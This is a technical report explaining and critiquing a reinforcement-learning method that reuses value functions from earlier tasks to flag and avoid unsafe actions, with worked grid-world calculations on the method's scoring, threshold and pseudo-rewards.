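# Using value functions from earlier tasks to steer reinforcement learning away from unsafe actions

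## Why learning by trial and error is unsafe, and what earlier tasks can contribute

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many steps it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward in the long run. However, an agent usually finds out that an action is harmful by taking it. This is harmless in a video game, but a robot that learns to get around furniture by driving into it can cause damage. Research on safe exploration looks for ways to limit such damage while the agent is still learning.

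Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed one way to make trial and error safer for agents that learn several tasks in the same environment. Their method uses what the agent learned on earlier tasks to identify actions that were bad in all of them, then steers the agent away from those actions while it learns the next task. Doan, Le and Ta (2025), in *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning*, tested the method in mazes with lava, argued that it blocks too many harmless actions, and added a fix. Both papers rest on a few standard ideas, which a small example can illustrate.

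### A grid world with walls

One of Karimpanal and colleagues' test environments is a floor plan of 21 by 24 cells. The agent occupies one cell and can move up, down, left or right. An ordinary step earns a reward of -0.1. A move into a wall earns -1 and leaves the agent where it was. Reaching the goal cell earns +1 and ends the episode (one attempt at the task).

Such a setting is called a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (here the agent's possible positions), a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function, and a discount factor between 0 and 1. The transition function, also called the dynamics, gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

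The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. It is 0.95 in this grid, so a reward ten steps later counts for $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of its full value. The optimal Q-function, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts as well as possible afterwards.

Take a cell with the goal directly to its right, open floor to its left and a wall above it. Moving right is worth 1. Moving left costs 0.1 and puts the agent two steps from the goal, a position worth -0.1 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.85, so the move is worth -0.1 + 0.95 × 0.85, or about 0.71. Moving up costs 1 and changes nothing, so its value is -1 + 0.95 × 1 = -0.05. (This is own arithmetic from the paper's rewards, as are the other grid calculations below; it ignores the small random noise that the paper adds to positions.)

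The optimal advantage gives the gap between an action and the best action in the same state:

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \max_{a'} Q^*(s,a')$$

For the three moves above, it is 0, about -0.29 and -1.05. It is never positive, and a large negative value means the agent had a much better action available.

Of course the agent does not start out with these values. In Q-learning, the standard way of estimating them, the agent keeps a table with one entry per state and action, and after each step it corrects the entry for the action it just took. It first combines the reward it received, *r*, with the discounted value of the best action in the next state, *s'*:

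$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

It then moves the old entry part of the way towards this better-informed estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,y - Q(s,a)\,]$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the new estimate and the old one, and the learning rate α sets how much of that difference the agent corrects at each step.

Suppose every entry starts at zero and α is 0.05, the value in the paper's grid experiment. One harmless step across open floor lowers the entry for that action to -0.005, and one collision lowers its entry to -0.05. The entry for moving into a wall the agent has not yet hit is still 0. So an agent that always picks the action with the highest entry will at first prefer moving into an untested wall to crossing floor it has already crossed safely.

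The agent also acts at random some of the time, since otherwise it might settle on the first passable route and never find a better one. Under epsilon-greedy exploration, it takes a random action with probability epsilon and the highest-valued action otherwise. Karimpanal and colleagues started epsilon at 1 in the grid and let it decay, so every move is random at first, and half of the moves in a corridor with a wall on either side are collisions. The table makes this worse because each collision corrects only one entry, so hitting the north wall of one cell leaves the entry for the north wall of the next cell unchanged.

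### Deep Q-networks

Tables quickly become impractical. The open textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the example of a robot whose state consists of six numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one for battery level and one for the distance to the nearest obstacle. If each number is divided into only 20 intervals and the robot has five actions to choose from, the table has 320 million entries. A table for camera images would be far larger.

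A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network. The network takes the state as input and outputs one estimated Q-value per action. All the estimates depend on the same weights, so a correction for one state also changes the estimates for similar states. This lets the agent generalise, which a table cannot do, but training on one part of the environment can also worsen the estimates for another part.

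Two additions keep the training stable enough to work. The first is a replay memory, a store of past transitions, each of which records a state, the action taken, the reward, the next state and whether the episode ended. Consecutive steps resemble one another, and a network that trained only on the latest ones would overfit to them, so the DQN trains on random batches from the store. The second addition deals with the fact that the network's training target contains a Q-value, and therefore moves whenever the network changes. A DQN computes the target from a delayed copy of the network, the target network, which it refreshes only slowly or at intervals:

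$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-)$$

Here θ⁻ is the weights of the delayed copy. Training adjusts the main network's weights to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and *y*. The agent still chooses actions epsilon-greedily, using the network's estimates.

### The first mistake and the repeated ones

Model-free agents learn values or policies directly, without building a model of what their actions do. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out in *Trial without Error* that, without prior knowledge, such an agent will not avoid a catastrophic action unless it has already tried that action or a similar one. A DQN that hits one wall may learn to avoid other walls that look alike, but it still has to hit the first one. A heavier penalty can't prevent that first collision, because the agent receives the penalty only after it acts.

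Even a heavy penalty cannot be relied on to stop a DQN from repeating a failure it has already experienced many times. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) tested a DQN on a toy problem in which a player on a slope earns more reward the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far in either direction. The state is a single number between 0 and 1, and the only actions are a small step left and a small step right. The player can do well simply by climbing when it is below some height and backing off when it is above it. The DQN quickly found a good policy, but with further training it collapsed into always moving right and went over the edge. In Cart-Pole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, the DQN settled into a constant rate of failures.

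Their explanation is that once the agent avoids the edge, it stops producing transitions that show a fall. The old ones eventually drop out of the replay memory, and the network keeps changing to fit the remaining data, with no examples of falls to keep its estimates near the edge accurate. This is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning when a neural network trains on new data. A table does not have this problem, because an entry changes only when the agent takes the corresponding action again.

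A smaller replay memory loses the evidence sooner. Karimpanal and colleagues ran one experiment on a small island surrounded by water, where the DQN's memory held 2,000 transitions and each episode lasted up to 100 steps. Twenty full-length episodes fill that memory (own arithmetic), and training ran for 2,000 episodes. According to Lipton and colleagues, a bigger memory only delays the problem, because falls become a vanishing share of the data even if the agent keeps everything. They also tried sampling the catastrophic states more often and saw no improvement over the plain DQN.

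Saunders and colleagues measured the same effect in three Atari games. They defined certain outcomes as catastrophic, such as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, which is harmless in the real game but easy to recognise. A human watched the agent for the first 4.5 hours and blocked every catastrophic action, then a classifier trained to imitate the human took over. For comparison, they trained another agent that was penalised for each catastrophe but no longer blocked. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could win in an episode. This agent learned to avoid most catastrophes, but its catastrophe rate did not appear to be approaching zero in any of the three games.

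To find out why, they went back to the blocked Pong agent and counted how often it *attempted* a catastrophic action, with learning on or off and with random or fixed action choice.

| Learning | Choice of action | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| On | Random, by the policy's probabilities | 0.012 (0.004) |
| On | Always the most probable action | 0.079 (0.017) |
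| Off | Random, by the policy's probabilities | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Off | Always the most probable action | 0 (0) |

Removing random action choice while the agent kept learning raised the rate of catastrophic actions. Only switching off learning lowered it, which suggests that the cause was forgetting rather than random choice. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3.

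These 2017 results come from one artificial hazard and an agent trained with A3C, which trains a policy network directly, so the exact rates are weak evidence about a DQN. But the pattern fits what Lipton and colleagues had seen in DQNs. Together, the two papers give a decent reason to keep knowledge about hazards outside the network that is still learning, so that further training cannot overwrite it.

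### What stays the same when the goal changes

Suppose the agent has learned to reach one goal in the grid, and the goal then moves. If the agent learns from scratch, it starts with a fresh table or network and bumps into the same walls again. This waste motivated Karimpanal and colleagues. They define a domain as a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function, and a task as a domain plus a reward function. Tasks in the same domain therefore differ only in their reward functions, and most work on this approach assumes that earlier and new tasks share a domain.

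The grid shows why this could be useful. A collision costs 1 and leaves the agent in place, so if *V(s)* is the value of the best action in a state, the advantage of hitting a wall there is:

$$A^*(s,\text{wall}) = -1 + 0.95\,V(s) - V(s) = -1 - 0.05\,V(s)$$

The best value is at most 1 and at least -2, which is what an agent would get by walking forever at -0.1 per step. So the advantage of hitting a wall is between -1.05 and -0.9 wherever the goal is. By contrast, the advantage of stepping left in the earlier example changes from about -0.29 when the goal is on the right to 0, the highest possible advantage, when the goal is on the left.

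However, the shared dynamics guarantee only that a wall stops the agent. The -1 for hitting it comes from the reward function, which is supposed to vary between tasks. If the penalty for a collision had been the usual 0.1, its advantage would lie between -0.15 and 0, and hitting a wall would look less bad than walking away from a nearby goal. The approach therefore also requires that the hazard reduced the agent's return in all the earlier tasks, because a hazard that had no effect on return would not be reflected in their Q-functions. An explicit penalty is one way to meet this requirement, and ending the episode is another. In the lava mazes of Doan and colleagues, the reward is zero everywhere except at the goal, but stepping into lava ends the episode, so the agent loses whatever reward it could still have earned.

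The agent also has accidents while learning the earlier tasks. In the grid, it had to learn four source tasks, each with its own goal, before the fifth could benefit, so the method reduces accidents only on later tasks. Doan and colleagues departed somewhat from the assumption by taking their source Q-functions from four different maze environments instead of from several goals in one fixed maze.

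### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards

Counting accidents requires first defining them. Doan and colleagues assume a known set of states that are safety violations, such as lava cells. An action is unsafe if it may lead directly from an ordinary state to a violation. An agent next to lava therefore has an unsafe action available, while an agent in the middle of an open floor has none. Other experiments count events, such as collisions with a wall, in which the agent never enters a forbidden state.

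A policy that causes no safety violations once trained may have caused thousands during training. Ray, Achiam and Amodei therefore recommended three measurements in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*: how well the finished policy performs the task, whether it keeps to the safety limits, and the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over the whole of training. The paper also introduced OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated environments for such tests.

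Suppose an agent has 10,000 collisions in its first 100,000 steps and none in the next 900,000. Its finished policy looks safe, but its cost rate over the full million steps is 0.01 collisions per step, and in the real world all 10,000 collisions would have done harm. Ray and colleagues insist that a measure of safety during learning cover all of the agent's experience, not just separate test runs. Karimpanal and colleagues follow this principle by reporting the running total of collisions, and Saunders and colleagues do so by reporting total catastrophes.

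Training can also be safe without the agent learning to act safely on its own. The blocked Pong agent caused no catastrophes during training, but it kept attempting them about once in a hundred episodes, and the blocker stopped it each time.

### Other ways to keep a learning agent safe

The best-known alternative is to write the safety requirement down. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more cost functions to the ordinary kind, separate from the reward, and a limit for each. The agent then looks for the policy with the most reward among those that stay within the limits:

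$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

Here $J_r$ is the expected reward of a policy, $J_{c_i}$ is the same quantity computed with the *i*-th cost in place of the reward, and $d_i$ is the limit. In the grid, the cost could be 1 per collision. Ray and colleagues prefer a separate cost and limit to a penalty inside the reward because nobody can work out the right penalty in advance. If it is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. But somebody has to supply the cost function and the limit, and the definition does not specify how the agent can respect the limit while it is still learning. Other methods need a policy already known to be safe as a starting point. A shield blocks unsafe actions. In the version that Karimpanal and colleagues discuss, its designers derive it beforehand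 from a formal safety specification by solving a game between the environment and the system. Safety critics are value functions trained on recorded failures, so they need those failures and a label for each.

Old Q-functions, by contrast, are left over from work the agent has already done. A person still had to specify the hazards when setting up the earlier tasks, by deciding that walls should carry a penalty or that lava should end the episode, but Karimpanal and colleagues avoid having to restate them as a separate constraint. Ray and colleagues conjecture that learned cost functions would carry over to new tasks, because a rule against striking people holds whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product may be of little help in assembling another. This reasoning applies less directly to Q-functions, because each one mixes the hazards of the environment with the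 route to a particular goal, and the two have to be separated first.

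## Finding the actions that earlier tasks agree are bad

In a single Q-function, an action can have a low value because it is unsafe or because it leads away from that task's goal. Comparing Q-functions from several tasks can help separate these cases, because hitting a wall is bad for every goal, while a step to the left is bad only for some. Karimpanal and colleagues used this difference to score each state-action pair. The score should be high only if the action was very bad in the source tasks and about equally bad in all of them.

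Earlier research had also combined solutions from previous tasks, but to find useful actions rather than bad ones. *What good are actions?* (Rosman and Ramamoorthy, 2012) used optimal policies from many tasks in the same state space to estimate how useful each action is in each state, then made a new agent explore the less useful actions less often. *Action Priors for Large Action Spaces in Robotics* (2021) likewise condenses the policies from earlier tasks into a probability distribution over actions. However, a record of an optimal policy's actions can't distinguish hitting a wall from taking a needless step backwards, because the policy does neither, whereas a Q-function also contains how bad each mistake is.

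### From Q-functions to a score

The test needs the optimal Q-functions of at least two source tasks. For a state *s* and an action *a*, it first computes the action's undesirability in each source task *i*:

$$w_i(s,a) = \left|\frac{A_i^*(s,a)}{\max_{a'} Q_i^*(s,a')}\right|$$

The numerator is the advantage, and the denominator is the value of the best action. The best action therefore has an undesirability of 0, and if all values are positive, an action worth half as much has one of 0.5. Karimpanal and colleagues divide by the best value to keep the result at or below 1.

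The second step is to take the mean over the N source tasks:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i(s,a)$$

The mean alone cannot distinguish an action that was terrible in one task and fine in the others from one that was moderately bad in all of them. So the method also measures agreement. A softmax turns the undesirabilities into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$w'_i = \frac{e^{w_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{w_j}}$$

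The normalised entropy then measures how evenly the weight is spread over the tasks:

$$H = -\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} w'_i \log w'_i}{\log N}$$

It is 1 if the action is equally undesirable in every task, and it approaches 0 if one task has nearly all the weight. With a single source task, log N is 0 and the formula is undefined.

Finally, the method selects the action in that state if the product of the two exceeds a threshold *t*:

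$$H \cdot \mu > t$$

The next stage uses the selected pairs to define pseudo-rewards for a new Q-function that steers the agent away from them. Every other pair counts as harmless. The agent can run the test on the states and actions it encounters while learning another task, so the test needs no extra steps in the environment, but the agent has to store all N source Q-functions.

### A worked example

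Take a cell next to a wall in Karimpanal and colleagues' grid, and suppose that the four source goals are 3, 5, 20 and 30 steps away. If there is no noise in the agent's position, the best value at a distance of *n* steps is:

$$V(n) = -2 + 3 \times 0.95^{\,n-1}$$

Hitting the wall is worth -1 + 0.95 *V(n)*, which gives the following figures. I calculated these, and the other scores below, from the paper's rewards and formulas.

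| Steps to the goal | Best value | Value of hitting the wall | Undesirability | Softmax weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.71 | -0.33 | 1.46 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.44 | -0.58 | 2.30 | 0.52 |
| 20 | -0.87 | -1.82 | 1.10 | 0.16 |
| 30 | -1.32 | -2.26 | 0.71 | 0.10 |

The mean is 1.39 and the normalised entropy is 0.87, so the score is about 1.21. This is well above the 0.35 that Karimpanal and colleagues set for *t* in the grid, so the test selects this collision.

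A step into a dead end, by contrast, takes the agent one step further from all four goals. Its undesirabilities are 0.37, 0.54, 0.13 and 0.05, and its score is about 0.27. The test correctly does not flag this step, which is harmless even though it was bad in every source task. The result differs from the wall's because the mistake is smaller, since the tasks agree even more closely about the dead end than about the wall (the entropy is 0.99).

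### What the threshold does

A lower threshold catches more of the real hazards, but it also selects more actions that only delay the agent, which makes the later bias more conservative. At *t* = 0.25, for instance, the test would also select the step into the dead end. A higher threshold excludes such steps but eventually misses collisions. In the grid, the undesirability of a wall falls towards 0.45 as the goal gets further away, so a threshold above 0.45 would miss walls when the goal is distant.

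Karimpanal and colleagues used 0.35 with four source tasks in the grid, 0.25 with four in the island environment, and 0.1 with three in Safety Gym. Doan and colleagues used 0.1 with four source mazes. The only guidance on the choice is a range. Karimpanal and colleagues derive the largest possible undesirability from the lowest and highest rewards in the domain and conclude that *t* must lie between 0 and:

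$$\left|\frac{r_{\min} - r_{\max}}{r_{\max}}\right|$$

For the grid, where rewards range from -1 to +1, this upper limit is 2. That is higher than the maximum of 1 that the scaling was meant to guarantee, and the wall in the example exceeds even 2 when the goal is five steps away.

### Little penalty for disagreement

The entropy term is supposed to remove actions that are undesirable in only one source task, but it barely lowers their scores. Suppose an action has an undesirability of 1 in one task and 0 in the other three, where it is the best available action. Its mean is 0.25 and its entropy is 0.91, so its score is 0.229. An action with an undesirability of 0.25 in all four tasks has the same mean and an entropy of 1, so its score is 0.25, only slightly higher.

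The softmax causes this because its weights depend on the differences between the undesirabilities, and a difference of 1 makes one weight only *e* (about 2.7) times as large as another. In the example, the one task that counts against the action gets 48% of the weight, and each of the others still gets 17%. If the method instead divided each undesirability by their sum, that one task would get all the weight, and both the entropy and the score would be 0.

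How much this matters depends on the threshold. With four source tasks, an action that is optimal in three of them can score at most about 0.33, however bad it is in the fourth. Such an action can't reach the grid's threshold of 0.35, but it can reach 0.25, since an undesirability of 1.2 in the fourth task gives a score of 0.26. An undesirability of 0.5 is enough to reach 0.1.

Even with a threshold of 0.35, the test can select an action that is the best move in one of the source tasks. Suppose an agent is in a corridor with three source goals 4, 5 and 6 steps to its left and the fourth to its right. A step to the right has undesirabilities of 0.44, 0.54, 0.70 and 0 in the four tasks. Its score is 0.41, so the test counts it as consistently undesirable, although every route to the fourth goal starts with it.

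### Best values near zero

The other problem comes from dividing by the best value. In the grid, this value is 1 next to the goal and falls towards -2 far away, crossing zero about nine steps from the goal, where it is -0.0097. Hitting a wall there loses about 1, as it does everywhere else, but after the division the action's undesirability is about 103.

A large undesirability might seem helpful, since this is a collision and the test should find it. But it ruins the entropy. If the second goal in the worked example is nine steps away instead of five, the softmax gives that one task practically all the weight. The mean rises to 26, the entropy drops to almost zero, and the product does too. The neighbouring distances also fail:

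| Steps to the second goal | Undesirability of the wall in that task | Mean | Entropy | Score | Selected at *t* = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.30 | 1.39 | 0.87 | 1.21 | Yes |
| 7 | 4.92 | 2.05 | 0.22 | 0.45 | Yes |
| 8 | 10.6 | 3.46 | 0.002 | 0.006 | No |
| 9 | 103 | 26.5 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | No |
| 10 | 9.10 | 3.09 | 0.007 | 0.02 | No |
| 11 | 4.86 | 2.03 | 0.23 | 0.47 | Yes |

So the test can miss the walls in a band around each source goal. The position noise in the paper's grid would shift this band a little but not remove it. Near zero, the best value changes by about 0.1 per step, so a long enough route will include a cell whose best value is within about 0.05 of zero. In that cell, the undesirability of a wall is around 20 or more.

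This is also why the stated range for *t* is wrong. For an action with a negative value, the undesirability grows without limit as the best value approaches zero. Karimpanal and colleagues reason that it is greatest when the action's value is as low as possible and the best value is as high as possible, but a higher best value increases both the gap and the number that divides it. If all four goals were eight steps away, hitting a wall would score 10.6, and a harmless step away from all of them would score 2.15, nearly twice the score of the wall in the worked example. No single threshold can separate harmless steps from collisions when the scores vary this much with the distance to the goal.

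The range is correct if no reward is negative, as in Doan and colleagues' lava mazes, where the only reward is at the goal. Every value then lies between 0 and the best value, so every undesirability lies between 0 and 1. But when undesirabilities never exceed 1, the entropy term has almost no effect, and the test depends almost entirely on whether the mean is above the threshold.

In the grid, the method would do better without the scaling. The unscaled gap for hitting a wall stays close to 1 at any distance, so the four tasks would agree almost perfectly and the score would be close to 1. But unscaled gaps are comparable only if all the source tasks use rewards of similar size, and the scaling was meant to remove that requirement.

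Karimpanal and colleagues published a map of the actions their test selected, and they report that most of these actions would cause collisions. This is fair evidence that the test rarely selects harmless actions in that grid with those four goals. It does not show what share of all possible collisions the test found, and values near zero would lower that share.

Undertrained source tasks cause similar trouble. The test assumes optimal Q-functions, but an agent that has learned a good route to its goal may hardly have visited some of the other rooms. If its Q-table started at zero and it never entered a cell, all four entries for that cell are still 0, and the undesirability is 0 divided by 0. If it has crossed the cell but never tried moving into the wall, that action may still have the highest value, as it does early in training.

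### How many source tasks, and which ones

Three or four source tasks are a small sample of the goals the agent might later have. Suppose all four source goals are in the same part of the building, 4, 5, 6 and 7 steps from the agent. A step away from them scores 0.67, almost twice the grid's threshold. If the next goal lies in that direction, the test marks a step toward it as one to avoid.

Sherstov and Stone (2005), in *Improving Action Selection in MDP's via Knowledge Transfer*, described an extreme form of this failure. Their method learns one task with all the available actions, then drops from every later task any action that the optimal policy for the first task never uses. In their example, the goal is in the southeast corner of a small grid, so the optimal policy moves only south and east. If the goal then moves to the northwest, the agent can hardly reach it from most cells. They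 also proved that the loss from dropping actions is at most a constant times the dissimilarity of the two tasks, measured by how far the values of the possible next states differ. With a discount factor of 0.95, the constant is about 27, so the bound allows a large loss even when the tasks differ slightly.

Karimpanal and colleagues' test is less drastic because it evaluates an action separately in each state and accounts for how bad the action was. But it also relies on the source tasks being representative, and adding more tasks does not help if their goals are all in one place.

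Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, measured how much the number of tasks matters in a related problem. Their method takes expert demonstrations and each task's reward function, and infers a safety constraint from the rewarding behaviour that the expert avoided. With only one task, the inferred constraint tends to be too strict, because forbidding everything the expert did not do would be enough to explain the demonstrations.

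The test used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside one had a cost of 1. The expert demonstrated ten tasks, each with a different combination of start and goal. A network trained on one task added nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Taking the average or maximum of the outputs of ten separately trained networks also failed to produce a reasonable map. A single network trained on data from all ten tasks approximately recovered the walls.

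The result for averaging raises doubts about Karimpanal and colleagues' approach, which also learns each task separately and combines the results afterwards. But the comparison is imperfect, because Kim and colleagues' networks learn from an expert who stays away from the walls. A Q-learning agent explores at random and hits many walls, so its Q-function contains direct evidence about places an expert would avoid.

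Kim and colleagues also worked out how many tasks would be enough in theory. Identifying the constraint exactly takes as many distinct optimal experts as there are pairs of states and actions, which would be 2,016 for a grid of 21 by 24 cells with four moves. Breaking the constraint must also bring more reward in each of these tasks, since otherwise the expert's restraint isn't evidence of a constraint. Far fewer tasks are enough if the aim is only to be safe on average and the old and new tasks are drawn at random from the same distribution. The number required then grows with the logarithm of the number of constraints considered. Neither result applies directly to undesirability scores, but it is sensible to require the same distribution for them too, because source goals in one wing of a building provide little information about tasks in another.

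Artificial tasks made from the experience of a single real one can add variety without many more accidents. While the agent learns the real task, Sherstov and Stone's algorithm picks a random fraction of the states, sets their values to random numbers, and learns a second value function in which those values stay fixed. When they fix a fifth of the states in their example, the optimal policy for the artificial task uses all four directions, even though the real goal is still in the southeast. If the fraction is too large, the artificial values no longer reflect how the environment works. Artificial tasks could also serve as additional sources for the undesirability test, although Karimpanal and colleagues did not try this.

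Another option is to choose the source tasks more carefully. *Probabilistic Policy Reuse in a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Fernández and Veloso, 2006) introduced the grid that Karimpanal and colleagues later used, along with a method that builds a library of old policies and adds a new one only if it differs enough from those already there. Their agent learned fastest when it followed an old policy whose goal was in the same room as the new one, and it did worse than an agent without any old policy when the old goal was very different. For finding shared hazards, however, source tasks with goals in different places are better, because they help distinguish actions that hit a wall from actions that only take a longer route to one goal.

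Features other than the goal's position can also make a source task misleading. *Sokoban* is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes to target locations. In a version discussed in *Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning* (2025), pushing the box to the target has a negative expected reward when the box's colour is fixed to yellow. An agent trained only on such variants would learn that the game's central action is bad, and several source tasks with the same flaw would agree.

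### Bad for every past goal, but not dangerous

Even with many well-chosen tasks, the test measures lost reward, not danger. If no source task has its goal in an empty storeroom, entering the room wastes time in all of them and is therefore consistently undesirable. But entering becomes necessary when a new task has its goal there. Doan and colleagues therefore distinguish unsafe actions, which they define by known violations, from merely undesirable ones.

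The test makes the opposite error, missing a hazard, when the hazard reduces reward little or not at all. Fernández and Veloso's original version of the grid gave a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 for everything else, including collisions. There, hitting a wall wastes one step and has an undesirability of 0.05 in every task, while a step away from the goal wastes two and has an undesirability of about 0.10. The harmless step is therefore rated worse than the collision, and both are well below a threshold of 0.35. The test finds walls in Karimpanal and colleagues' version because that version adds a penalty of 1 for hitting a wall.

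Their threshold cannot rule out either kind of error. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) also looks for a constraint shared by several tasks, but its method can guarantee that nothing allowed is forbidden. Under its assumptions about the demonstrations and the known constraints, the method can recover an underapproximation of the true constraint, which may miss part of what is forbidden. It learns from demonstrations that are already safe, whereas the undesirability test can use the Q-functions of agents that had accidents while learning.

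Lava in Doan and colleagues' mazes lies between the two errors. Stepping into it ends the episode with no reward, so its undesirability is 1 in any task where the agent could still have reached the goal. But only two of the four source environments contain lava, and the other two have ordinary walls in its place. If the Q-functions from the mazes without lava don't rate stepping into it as undesirable, the score is 0.46. That is well above the threshold of 0.1, so the test can still detect a hazard that half of the source tasks lack. But the low threshold also flags actions that were moderately bad in a single maze.

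## Learning a prior Q-function and carrying it to a changed environment

The selection test produces a list of suspect actions. To steer an agent away from them, Karimpanal and colleagues train another Q-function, the prior Q-function or $Q_P$, which should give these actions low values and all others zero. The environment provides no rewards for this training, so they compute pseudo-rewards from the source Q-functions.

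### Recovering a reward from a Q-function

The term in brackets in the Q-learning update is called the temporal-difference error, or TD error. Training drives it towards zero. If it is exactly zero for a step from *s* to *s'*, the reward for that step follows from the Q-function alone:

$$r = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

In the grid cell five steps from a source goal, the best value is 0.44 and the value of hitting the wall is -0.58. The agent stays in the same cell after the collision, so the recovered reward is -0.58 - 0.95 × 0.44, which rounds to -1. A source goal 20 steps away also gives -1, because subtracting the discounted value of the next state removes the effect of the route to the goal and leaves only the penalty for the collision. The same calculation gives -0.1 for a harmless step in any direction. This arithmetic is the report's own, as are the other calculations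 and derivations below unless a source is named.

The formula gives a reward function even when the Q-function is wrong. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how rewards determine policies, proves that any continuous Q-function is optimal for the reward function this formula gives, averaged over the possible next states. A half-trained Q-function therefore yields a reward under which it would be correct, so the mistake can't be detected from the recovered reward alone. Karimpanal and colleagues acknowledge that the TD error is rarely exactly zero and treat the recovered reward as an approximation.

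The accuracy of the approximation depends on the kind of error. With a discount factor of 0.95, if a network overestimates every value by 0.5, most of the error cancels and the recovered reward is off by only 0.025. If it overestimates only the next state by 0.5, the recovered reward is off by 0.475, nearly half the penalty for a collision.

The dynamics also have to match. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states that Q-functions and rewards correspond one to one when the policy, the dynamics and the discount factor are all fixed. Combining an old Q-function with a transition that was impossible in its original environment gives a number that is not a reward from any of the earlier tasks.

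### From recovered rewards to a pseudo-reward

For each flagged action, the pseudo-reward is a weighted average of the N recovered rewards:

$$r_P(s,a,s') = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w'_i(s,a)\,\big[\,Q_i^*(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i^*(s',a')\,\big]$$

The weights are the softmax weights from the selection test, so tasks in which the action was more undesirable count for more. Karimpanal and colleagues then limit the result to between -1 and 1. An action that the test does not flag gets 0.

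For a wall in the grid, all four recovered rewards are -1, so the pseudo-reward is -1 whatever the weights. If the test wrongly flags a step into a dead end, the pseudo-reward is only -0.1. The pseudo-reward is a useful second check because the undesirability of both actions varies with the distance to the goal, while their recovered rewards do not.

With larger rewards, however, the cap can erase the difference. The island environment comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a suite of small test environments in which the default reward is -1 per step and +50 for reaching the goal. If the source tasks used these defaults, a harmless step that the test wrongly flags already gets the minimum pseudo-reward of -1, so a step into water cannot get less, however large its penalty was. Dividing all rewards by the largest one before applying the method would avoid the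 problem.

Clipping itself is common when recovering rewards from values. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) describes a method that uses the same subtraction to infer the reward behind demonstrated behaviour. The method clips each recovered reward at an adjustable threshold, rescales it by a running mean and standard deviation, and trains a separate network to predict the result. An adjustable threshold would also have preserved the difference between water and harmless steps on the island.

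### Training on the target task's own steps

The agent learns $Q_P$ while working on another task. After each step, it updates its Q-function for that task using the ordinary reward. It also scores the action with the source Q-functions, computes the pseudo-reward $r_P$, and uses $r_P$ to update $Q_P$ by the same rule.

This works because Q-learning is off-policy, so it can learn the best behaviour for one reward from actions the agent chose for a different reason. However, Karimpanal and colleagues note that training converges to the right values only if the agent explores the states and actions sufficiently.

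They say that recovering the rewards takes at most $N|A|$ queries to the stored networks per step, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. This bound does not depend on the size of the state space. With four source tasks and four actions, it is 16 values. The count is right if the agent reuses the values it computed one step earlier, when the present state was the next state. A DQN outputs the values of all actions at once, so in practice the agent needs only one pass through each source network per step.

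The selection test needs only a state and an action, so the agent can run it before it moves. But the pseudo-reward depends on the next state, which the agent learns only by moving. If $Q_P$ is a table that starts at zero, its entry for moving into a wall stays at zero until the agent hits that wall. One hit makes the entry lower than the others, but an agent that trains $Q_P$ from scratch during the target task still has to hit each wall once to learn to avoid it. Karimpanal and colleagues' grid experiment used a prior that was already trained. They mention random exploratory actions as one way to gather the steps for that training, and these actions also cause collisions.

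Karimpanal and colleagues tried neither replaying steps recorded during the source tasks nor running the selection test directly before each action, though either would avoid new accidents. A trained $Q_P$ still has some advantages over running the test directly. It condenses N networks into one, it can generalise to similar states if it is a network, and the agent can keep it after discarding the source Q-functions.

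### What the prior contains

In most cases, $Q_P$ does not lower the value of moves that lead towards a hazard several steps away, even though a Q-function normally accounts for an action's later consequences.

Suppose that no pseudo-reward is positive and that every state has at least one unflagged action. The most an agent can then earn in pseudo-rewards is 0, and it can always earn exactly 0 by sticking to unflagged actions. The best value of every state is therefore 0, which leaves:

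$$Q_P^*(s,a) = r_P(s,a) + \gamma \times 0 = r_P(s,a)$$

Under these conditions, the fully trained $Q_P$ equals the immediate pseudo-reward, or its average if the next state is random. In the grid, hitting a wall has a value of -1, and walking up to the wall has a value of 0. A network trained to predict the pseudo-reward directly, as in the loop-free method, would learn the same values from a training target that stays fixed.

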